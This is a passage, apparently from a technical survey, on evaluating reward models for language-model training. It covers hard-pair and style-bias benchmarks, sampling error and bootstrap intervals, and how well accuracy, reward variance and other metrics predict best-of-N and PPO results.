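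Using a different reward model to define difficulty only partly solves the problem. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025) reports that reward models do worse on difficult pairs, but it measures difficulty by how close a pretrained reward model's scores for the two responses are. Other reward models are likely to do worse on the same pairs. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025), prompt difficulty was computed separately from the scores of two reward models with different training data, and the two measures had a Spearman correlation of about 0.72.

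A test set can have the same bias. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares programs and language models that check mathematical answers on 168 cases in which the language model o3 and the rule-based checker math-verify disagreed. The paper acknowledges that this selection is adversarial for math-verify. Math-verify's accuracy on those cases therefore doesn't measure how often it fails on hard answers in general.

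### Style and substance in RM-Bench

"Hard" can also mean that a pair contains a misleading cue, whatever the difficulty of the task. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, used the length and formatting of responses as the cue. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a correct response and one with an error. The researchers then produced three versions of each: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt, in three groups:

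- **Easy:** the correct response is longer or more formatted than the wrong one.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response is longer or more formatted.

In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

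The next table gives accuracy in percent. The 2024 results come from Liu and colleagues and the 2025 results from *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 2024 | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 2024 | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
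| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 |

The first two models are a real example of the reversed ranking. Skywork's average is 0.6 points higher than Nemotron's, but its hard accuracy is 9.5 points lower. Among the 2025 models, going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raises easy accuracy by 1.6 points and hard accuracy by 15.3. The larger model scores 70.1% on hard pairs, well above the 2024 Skywork model's 46.6%, so the poor results of 2024 no longer describe the best reward models.

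High accuracy on hard pairs doesn't show that a scorer judges substance well, because one that always chose the plainer response would get every hard pair right and every easy pair wrong. SOLAR seems to slightly prefer plainer responses, since it does better on hard pairs than on easy ones. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) found that existing models with separate scores for several qualities tended to do badly on easy and normal pairs, even though their accuracy on hard pairs was not among the worst. Accuracy on normal pairs is the best single measure of how well a scorer judges substance, because both responses have the same style and a preference for long or short responses can't raise it much.

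The average for a hard group can also hide differences between domains. Skywork's hard accuracy of 46.6% in 2024 is an average over four domains. It was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so chat and safety must have averaged about 64%. An accuracy near 30% is worse than random guessing, and best-of-two selection on such pairs would choose the wrong response more than twice as often as the right one.

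RM-Bench gives each domain equal weight in its average, which affects the ranking. The benchmark has 529 mathematics prompts but only 129 chat prompts, so each chat prompt has about four times the weight of a mathematics prompt. Nemotron averages 69.5%, ahead of InternLM2-7B-Reward, which is better at mathematics but averages 67.1%. If every prompt had equal weight, InternLM2-7B-Reward would lead with 71.4% to Nemotron's 70.0%.

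### Accuracy on harder mathematics

Mathematics is a clearer test of how reward models perform on harder tasks. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether models can find the mistakes in step-by-step solutions. The models tested include process reward models, which score each step instead of the whole response. The problems come from four datasets and range from school level in GSM8K to Olympiad level in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The F1 scores below come from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) and *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025). An F1 score is high only if a model both finds errors in wrong solutions and accepts correct ones.

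| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| o1-mini (LLM judge) | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Skywork-PRM-7B scores slightly higher than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K on school-level problems but less than half as high on Olympiad-level problems, so a developer who tested only on GSM8K would choose the wrong model. *ProcessBench* warns that its human labels may be less accurate for Olympiad problems, but label errors can't explain most of Skywork's drop, since o1-mini still scores above 80 against the same labels. The benchmark may even understate the difficulty, because the annotation process discarded some solutions, which may have been for particularly hard problems.

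The decline may come mainly from failing to recognise correct solutions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues asked their 15 language models to judge whether solutions to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems were correct. As problems became harder, the models accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong ones they rejected showed no clear trend. If a verifier only accepts or rejects, and ties get half credit, its pairwise accuracy is the average of these two shares. A fall in the first share from 90% to 60% would lower pairwise accuracy by 15 points. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also found that errors by stronger language models were harder to detect, so accuracy on hard problems also depends on which model wrote the solutions.

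Some reward models do worse than chance on research-level mathematics. Son and colleagues tested two reward models that specialise in mathematics. Each problem had nine solutions written by language models, four of them correct, and one written by an expert. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B scored a correct solution above a wrong one only 34% of the time, and AceMath-72B-RM did so only 21% of the time. The solution AceMath chose as best was correct 8% of the time, although nearly half of the candidates were correct.

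A preference for some feature that is more common in wrong solutions is a better explanation for the reward models' poor results than limited computation. The expert solutions were often terse, and AceMath never scored one above the average wrong solution. Son and colleagues attribute the results to computation, since each reward model scored a solution once while the LLM judges ran 64 times. But less computation should bring accuracy closer to 50%, not far below it. The researchers also had to extend the reward models' input limits to fit long solutions, which may have made their scores less accurate.

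The LLM judges did better. On average, they scored correct solutions higher than wrong ones, even on problems that the same models almost never solved, though the gap shrank sharply as problems became harder.

### Training on easy tasks and testing on hard ones

People can label easy tasks more reliably than hard ones, so developers would like to train a reward model on easy tasks and use it on hard ones. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They trained process reward models on MATH problems at levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels. They judged the reward models by how much the models improved the policy's answers, not by pairwise accuracy.

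The reward models helped at levels 4 and 5 when the policy generated many solutions and each solution's reward set the weight of its answer in a vote. This weighted vote beat an unweighted majority vote by more on hard problems than on easy ones.

The gains from reinforcement learning were much more uneven. In one experiment, training with such a reward model raised the policy's accuracy on the 500 test problems from 19.8% to 29.4%. Accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on easy problems, but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on hard ones. The policy solved about seven more of the roughly 262 hard problems, which could be due to chance.

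Sun and colleagues also trained a reward model on introductory programming problems and used it to choose among programs written by Code Llama 34B. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Problems | One program | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 introductory | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| 300 interview-level | 3.3 | 10.7 |
| 100 competition-level | 0.0 | 3.0 |

The interview-level result is good evidence that the reward model's scoring generalizes to somewhat harder problems. The competition-level gain is only three problems. Both figures also depend on the policy, because no reward model can select a correct program if all 16 are wrong. Pairwise accuracy on prompts with both correct and incorrect programs would separate the reward model's ability to select correct programs from the policy's ability to write them.

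Results from process reward models offer further support. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* reports that a model trained only on MATH problems did better than a similar-sized Skywork model on both Olympiad-level datasets. The MATH-trained model started from an older base model, so a better base model probably doesn't explain its lead.

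The evidence on models that answer questions, rather than score answers, is mixed. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* found that training on easy data gave 70% to 100% of the improvement from training on hard data, though this share may fall when the difference in difficulty is large. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* divided questions into ten levels and found less transfer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of college-level knowledge, training on the easiest level helped with nearby levels but much less with the upper half. It also found that training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones. Reward models may generalise differently, but developers should test them at each difficulty level they will face, including the easy ones.

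### Pairs on which reward models disagree most

Most random pairs don't help to distinguish two good reward models, because both order them correctly. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, from January 2026, instead looks for the pairs on which two models differ most:

1. Collect 1,000 prompts, and have five language models respond to each.
2. Score all responses with each reward model, and rescale its scores to run from 0 to 1.
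3. For each two reward models, A and B, and each pair of responses, compute the size of (A's score difference) − (B's score difference).
4. Keep the ten pairs of responses with the largest values.
5. Have a judge, here Claude Sonnet 4, choose the better response in each pair.

If A scores two responses 0.8 and 0.3 and B scores them 0.4 and 0.7, the differences are 0.5 and −0.3, so the value in step 3 is 0.8. Ten reward models can be paired in 45 ways, which gives 450 pairs of responses to judge. Judging every pair of responses would take 10,000 comparisons. The ranking changed little over five runs with different prompts and language models, while rankings from the same number of randomly chosen pairs were much less stable.

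The reward models' rates of agreement with the judge on their selected pairs ranged from 24.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B to 91.6% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. Malik and colleagues report the reverse order for these two models on RewardBench 2, where the Llama model averages 84.1 and the Gemma model 75.8.

These rates measure how often a model agrees with the judge when it and another model prefer different responses. They don't measure how often models disagree or how accurate each one is overall, so the last model's rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that it is wrong on three-quarters of hard tasks. Because exactly one model in each disagreement agrees with the judge, the average over all models is 50% by construction, and the ten published rates average 49.9%. Even among ten excellent reward models, some would have rates below 50%.

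The method also can't find mistakes that the models share. If all ten score a polished but wrong proof above a correct one, their score differences are similar and the method is unlikely to select the pair. A fixed set of hard tasks with reliable labels can reveal these mistakes.

The judge's preferences matter too. In one example, about a lemming jumping off a cliff, Claude preferred the more comprehensive answer and a Skywork model preferred the shorter one, which could be a matter of taste. But on a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time.

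Fine-tuning a reward model on 4,500 of the selected pairs raised its RewardBench 2 average from 56.8 to 59.9. Its mathematics score rose by 4.5 points, but its score on Focus, which tests whether a response answers the prompt, fell by 5.4.

### Sampling error in small groups

Hard groups are often small, which makes their accuracy uncertain. If n pairs are independent and a is the measured accuracy, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

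a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

For 55% accuracy on 200 hard pairs, this gives a margin of ±6.9 points, or a range of about 48% to 62%. The model's true accuracy could be no better than chance or clearly above it. Narrowing the margin to ±3 points would require about 1,060 pairs.

This uncertainty also affects an average of group accuracies. If a test has 800 easy pairs at 95% accuracy and 200 hard pairs at 55%, the confidence interval is ±1.8 points for the average over all pairs and ±3.5 points for the unweighted average of the two groups. Evaluators who want a precise figure for hard tasks should collect extra hard pairs, then weight each group by its share of actual use when they compute a total.

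#### Resampling by prompt

The formula gives too narrow an interval when several pairs come from the same prompt, because a model that misjudges one of them often misjudges the others. In RM-Bench, each prompt has three hard pairs that differ only in style, so the 228 code prompts give 684 hard pairs. At an accuracy of 30.7%, the interval is 3.5 points either way if all 684 pairs are independent, and 6.0 points if the model always gets a prompt's three pairs all right or all wrong.

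Resampling by prompt, a form of the bootstrap, takes this into account:

1. From the hard group, draw as many prompts as it contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Include all pairs from each drawn prompt, once for every time it was drawn.
3. Compute the accuracy.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

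Drawing individual pairs instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. If variants of one problem appear as separate prompts, the evaluator should draw them together as a group. With only about a dozen prompts, even this method is unreliable, because the sample may not cover the full variety of hard tasks.

#### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two reward models judge the same pairs, only the pairs on which one is right and the other wrong affect the difference between them. If A alone is right on x of n pairs and B alone on y, the difference in accuracy is (x − y)/n, and its standard error for independent pairs is

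√(x + y − (x − y)²/n) / n

The table applies this to the two models from the start of the section, with invented counts that match their accuracies.

| Pairs | Only A right | Only B right | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 44 | 12 | A ahead by 4.0 ± 1.8 points |
| 200 hard | 15 | 45 | B ahead by 15.0 ± 7.3 points |
| All 1,000 | 59 | 57 | A ahead by 0.2 ± 2.1 points |

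The test gives no reason to prefer either model overall, but it shows real differences in both groups. Ignoring the pairing and treating the two models' accuracies on hard tasks as independent would widen the margin of error for their difference from 7.3 to 9.6 points. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is even less sensitive. On hard tasks, these intervals run from 43% to 57% and from 58% to 72%, so they barely separate even though the difference is more than twice its paired margin of error.

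When each prompt has several pairs, the evaluator can also resample by prompt here, using the same drawn prompts for both models and recording the difference each time. Testing many groups makes it more likely that some will show a difference by chance. Five difficulty levels in four domains make 20 comparisons, and if two models were equally good in all of them, about one comparison would still show a difference at the 95% level. Choosing the groups that matter before scoring the models reduces this risk, and a surprising result in any other group needs to be confirmed on new prompts.

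## Checking which metrics predict selection and training results

A metric helps developers choose a reward model only if it predicts the results of selection or training with that model. To check this, researchers compute each metric for several reward models, then use each model to select responses or train a policy. They then measure how closely each metric tracks the results.

Each reward model supplies only one data point for the correlation between a metric and training results, however many responses go into the metric. Training a separate policy for each reward model is expensive. The training experiments described here compare at most 17 reward models, so their correlations are uncertain. Having people judge all the resulting policies would also be expensive, so most studies treat another reward model's score as the true reward.

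### Ten reward models with reversed labels

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on about 105,000 preference pairs, randomly reversing a different share of the labels for each model. They then used each model in turn as a stand-in for human judgement while testing the other nine, which gave 90 combinations.

They used each tested model in two ways, starting from the policy Llama 3 8B Instruct. One was best-of-N selection, with 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts. The other was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes high-scoring responses more likely in small, limited steps. The outcome was the share of the possible gain:

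outcome = (final true reward − starting true reward) / (best true reward − starting true reward)

The final reward comes from optimising for the tested reward model, and the best reward comes from optimising for the true reward. For best-of-N selection, this measure equals recovery computed from totals over all prompts. The paper calls it a measure of regret, although higher values are better.

Pairwise accuracy on RewardBench's response pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-N outcome and 0.61 with the PPO outcome. Reward models with similar accuracy still led to quite different results. The PPO figure is rough, because an appendix gives 0.48 for what seems to be the same set-up, and 0.67 when PPO includes a moderate penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

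Developers mainly want to know whether the most accurate reward model gives the best result. Wen and colleagues scored the most accurate model 1 if it led to the best outcome, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Picking one of the nine models at random would average 0.31, so choosing by accuracy helps a good deal but often misses the best model.

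#### Comparing the metrics

In a second test, Wen and colleagues sampled new responses and computed several metrics on five of them per prompt. The table shows each metric's Spearman correlation with the outcomes. The ± values are the spread over 64 random draws of test responses.

| Metric | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 ± 0.039 | 0.642 ± 0.047 |
| Accuracy, five responses | 0.656 ± 0.015 | 0.671 ± 0.018 |
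| Kendall's tau, five responses | 0.665 ± 0.016 | 0.686 ± 0.019 |
| Spearman's rho, five responses | 0.664 ± 0.015 | 0.680 ± 0.019 |
| Pearson's r, five responses | 0.663 ± 0.012 | 0.685 ± 0.016 |
| Recovery, best of five | 0.666 ± 0.020 | 0.670 ± 0.024 |
| Calibration error, five responses | 0.173 ± 0.016 | 0.063 ± 0.014 |

Calibration error, which measures how far the preference probabilities implied by the score gaps are from the actual frequencies, barely predicted selection or training results. The other metrics all predicted them about equally well. Tau's small lead over accuracy isn't a real advantage. Without ties, the two always rank reward models in the same order, so the lead can come only from rare ties or from the random draws.

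Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five raised accuracy's correlation by 0.02 to 0.03, more than switching between accuracy, tau and rho did. It also cut the spread by more than half. Five responses contain ten pairs instead of one, so part of the improvement comes from having more data. When Wen and colleagues held the total number of responses constant, adding responses per prompt still generally worked better than adding prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew.

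The advice changes if raters can make only a limited number of comparisons. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy raters who sorted responses by comparing two at a time, and held the number of comparisons constant. Under this limit, using more responses per prompt improved predictions of best-of-N results, though the gains shrank quickly, and did not significantly improve predictions of PPO results.

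#### Choosing the test responses and prompts

The source of the test responses affected prediction more than the choice among accuracy, tau and rho did. Accuracy's correlation with best-of-N results was 0.75 on RewardBench's original pairs, 0.70 on pairs from the older chatbot Vicuna 7B, and 0.64 on pairs from the policy itself. For PPO results, the correlation was highest on the policy's own responses (0.65) and lowest on Vicuna's (0.53). Testing on the policy's own responses therefore didn't consistently improve prediction in this experiment.

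Pairs of one very good and one middling response also predicted PPO results best, while pairs of one middling and one poor response best predicted best-of-N results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to compare better responses later in training. The best-of-N result is more surprising, because selecting the best of 1,280 responses should depend on how the reward model scores the top ones.

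Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results in mathematics, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on the other four categories. This is a good reason to test a reward model on the kind of task it will face. In the PPO experiment, however, mathematics accuracy had a correlation of only 0.15 with mathematics results. Training on one kind of prompt may affect responses to others, which would weaken the correlation.

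All these results come from reward models that differ mainly in how much random label noise was in their training data. Real reward models also have systematic preferences, for example for long responses, which may matter more in training. When Wen and colleagues compared reward models trained on different amounts of data, accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well. They suggest that these models were too similar in accuracy, which would be range restriction again, but among reward models instead of responses.

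### Nine policies judged by Chatbot Arena users

Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. Their experiment, part of the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations, worked as follows:

1. Sample 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Have each of nine reward models score them, and pair its top-scoring response with another at a randomly chosen rank.
3. Train a copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of pairs and generates no new responses during training.
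4. Let Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and turn their 12,190 votes into ratings.

The benchmark has 12 metrics. Those based on its older set of human votes include pairwise accuracy and the rank correlations rho and tau, which compare the reward model's ranking of 20 language models with the voters' ranking. Those based on right and wrong answers include accuracy, best-of-32 results and the area under the ROC curve. This area is the chance that a random right response scores above a random wrong one, after rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1.

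Accuracy on human votes predicted the policies' ratings best, and the paper reports an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77 between the two. Correlations between rankings of language models barely predicted the ratings.

Frick and colleagues attribute this to the fact that accuracy measures agreement on each individual preference, while a ranking of language models averages over many. Athene-RM-8B, one of the nine reward models, ordered only 65% of the individual votes correctly, but its ranking of the 20 language models had a rho of 0.91 with the voters' ranking. DPO trains on choices between responses to the same prompt, so errors that cancel out in a ranking of language models still enter the training data.

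Wen and colleagues found that tau and rho did as well as accuracy, but they calculated both over responses to the same prompt. The tau and rho that failed here compare whole systems, so the two results don't conflict.

#### How much nine policies can establish

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared dozens of combinations of metric and prompt category, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to chance. The next table gives each reward model's accuracy on right and wrong answers and the rating of the policy trained with it. The untrained policy was rated 1178.

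| Reward model | Accuracy on right and wrong answers | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 0.62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 0.63 | 1173 |
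| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.61 | 1172 |

Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models brought no measurable improvement. The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.60 but falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B, so a single reward model can change whether a metric looks useful.

Accuracy on human votes may also have had an advantage in this test. The votes and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena users, who probably share many preferences, and 7,000 of the training prompts came from the same pool of votes as the benchmark. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the ratings for response style, metrics based on human votes predicted them slightly less well, while metrics based on right and wrong answers predicted them as well as before.

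A reward model's weakest categories predicted the results better than its average. The correlation for accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used a low quantile of each model's standardised category scores. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training. That idea is consistent with the argument for reporting hard tasks separately, but with nine policies, so small a rise is not evidence by itself.

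Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. The nine reward models were all popular and mostly chosen for their high RewardBench scores, so the result shows that the benchmark could no longer separate the leading models, not that a low score would have been better.

### Selection with 113 reward models, PPO with 17

In the largest test of selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses from the policy Tulu 3 8B SFT. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and general chat. The models' average scores on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their average best-of-16 results. If the reward models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.82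 to 0.91, but some are variants that the team trained itself, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Scores on factual accuracy correlated most strongly with the overall results, while scores on the mathematics subset predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. The 113 reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the same benchmark might be much less predictive among the top ten.

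Evidence on process reward models is less encouraging. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, found that models with higher benchmark scores tended to be better at guiding a policy towards correct answers, but the scores did not reliably predict which model was best. Skywork-PRM-7B had only moderate benchmark results, and its scores fall steeply on Olympiad problems, yet it ranked first on four of six tasks. The rankings also changed depending on which policy was being guided.

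Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same starting policy with 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training, and a version trained with DPO on similar preference data averaged 60.3. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that performed about as well as the DPO version. Above a fairly low threshold, a higher benchmark score no longer meant a better policy.

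Even high-scoring reward models did much worse when they came from a different starting model than the policy, such as Llama Instruct instead of a Tulu model, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The different starting model had the stronger effect. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying a top reward model's training recipe, using one's own base model and prompts, rather than downloading the model itself.

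Each PPO result comes from the best checkpoint found over a variety of training settings. This probably makes the reward models look more alike than they would in a single long run, because it leaves out any decline later in training.

### Perfect accuracy with slow training

Razin and colleagues explain one way an accurate reward model can fail in reinforcement learning. A policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. If the responses it usually produces all get nearly the same score, training changes it little, even if the reward model ranks those responses correctly.

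Suppose a policy produces responses a, b and c with equal probability, and people rank them in that order. Reward model X scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0. Reward model Y scores them 0.9, −0.6 and −0.5. X orders all three pairs correctly and Y only two. In the simplest kind of policy, each response has one adjustable number that sets its probability, and a training step changes this number in proportion to

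probability × (score − average score)

For response a, this comes to 0.003 with X and 0.32 with Y, so Y pushes the policy towards the best response almost 100 times as hard.

Multiplying X's scores by 50 would fix this example, but rescaling doesn't help if a reward model gives widely spread scores to responses that the policy almost never produces and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. The relevant measure of spread is reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two random responses from the policy. Computing it requires no human ratings.

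Their first theorem gives a minimum time for the average reward to rise by a fixed amount, whether one measures the true reward or the reward model's. This minimum is proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The main step in the proof is to show that low variance makes the objective flat both at the starting policy and near it, so the policy can't quickly reach a steeper region.

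A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that orders almost every pair wrongly. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it scores one good response much higher than everything else. The proof uses a simplified policy and shows only that such reward models exist. The theorem is not a reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because at almost any level of accuracy, training is fast with some reward models and slow with others.

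According to a third theorem, the best reward model also depends on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's likely responses but not another's.

#### Testing reward variance

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data, ranging from only responses by the policy, Pythia 2.8B, to only responses by other models. They used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and built a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

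| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy's responses | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

Training with the squeezed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. In the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), using one of the trained reward models even raised the true reward more than using the true reward itself, which had a variance of only 0.256.

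After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train with. Reward variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rank the five trained models in exactly the same order, so we can't tell from those five which matters more. The squeezed reward is good evidence that low variance can slow training, but the experiment doesn't show how often low variance limits real reward models.

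The five reward models show the risk of testing on responses from models other than the policy. The one trained only on such responses is the most accurate on them and the least accurate on the policy's own. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this tended to work poorly for training policies. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses, but their reward models were all trained on responses from the same sources.

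A further experiment used four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and, as the theory predicts, its own score rose the most during training. High variance helps a policy raise the reward model's score faster, whether or not that score is accurate. RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, so the true reward did not rise as much.

Reward variance doesn't matter for best-of-N selection, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. This helps explain why accuracy usually predicts selection results better than it predicts reinforcement learning results.

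### When further optimisation makes responses worse

Training can also optimise a policy too strongly for a flawed reward model's score. The score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it.

Wen and colleagues show that, in their example of normally distributed quality and noise, the expected gain in true quality is a fixed share of the gain in the model's score:

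true gain / gain in model score = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

The share of the apparent gain that is real equals r², the square of the correlation between quality and the model's score. At a pairwise accuracy of 0.75, r² is 0.5, so half of the apparent gain is real. At 0.65, only about a fifth is. More optimisation widens the gap between apparent and real quality, but never makes the responses worse.

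True quality actually declines only when there is another kind of error, such as the earlier example of rare flawed responses that get the highest scores. Wen and colleagues found both patterns in their best-of-N experiment. True quality barely fell under stronger selection when the reward model with no reversed labels served as the true reward, but it declined clearly for almost all the tested models when the one with 15% reversed labels did. Pairs of tested and true reward models with similar accuracy could show either pattern, so accuracy alone did not predict whether true quality would decline.

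Frick and colleagues saw similar declines when they checked programs with tests instead of using a simulated true reward. For many reward models, the selected program was less likely to be correct when the model chose from more candidates.

Good selection results don't guarantee stable training either. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models trained with different loss functions did about equally well at best-of-N selection on 500 prompts. Under PPO, two of them soon began to make the policy worse, as measured by a stronger reward model. PPO can move the policy towards responses it rarely produced before, including ones that exploit reward model errors no best-of-N test would find.

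### Further tests from 2026

Reward models that write out their reasoning can also have nearly equal accuracy but opposite effects on the policies they are used to train. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such models. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had accuracies of 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. When each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, the reward rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

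Lai and colleagues attribute this to reward models making the right choice for the wrong reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it has bullet points. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match the reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The explanation is plausible because a policy can learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. But two reward models can differ in many other ways, and the same language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them.

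The choice of agreement measure can make a benchmark look more predictive than it is. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their results in best-of-N selection and PPO training. The NDCG, a measure from search engines that gives most weight to the top of a ranking, is 0.92 for best-of-N and 0.93 for PPO, while the Spearman correlations are 0.26 and 0.37. Two older benchmarks did worse on both measures, with Spearman correlations between 0.03 and 0.14 and NDCG values of 0.66 to 0.70. Since even these weak correlations came with NDCG values well above zero, NDCG can't be read on the same scale as a correlation.

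#### Errors that help training

Pairwise accuracy penalizes every wrongly ordered pair equally. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors do no harm in reinforcement learning and that others speed it up.

Suppose a policy gives an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. A training step pushes the policy towards a response by the response's probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average. This is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the excellent response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore moves towards the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time, because the excellent one becomes even rarer.

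Suppose a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1 as well. The average drops to −0.98, and only the excellent response gets a positive push, so the error removes the trap. But the error would hurt best-of-16 selection, because about 85% of samples of 16 contain no excellent response, and the reward model would then choose at random between mediocre and bad ones.

Shang and colleagues use this idea to adjust accuracy. When a reward model scores the worse response above the better one, they don't count it as an error if the worse response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. The adjusted measure requires sampling from the policy, so a reward model gets a different value for each policy.

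They tested it by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. The adjusted accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by adjusted accuracy usually gave a gain closer to the best available. But the Spearman correlations were all below 0.4, and some were negative.

These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The difference in reward models is a likely reason. Wen and colleagues' ten models had the same design and differed in the share of reversed labels, so a more accurate model was usually better in other respects too. The 13 public models differed in many ways at once, which is closer to the choice developers face.
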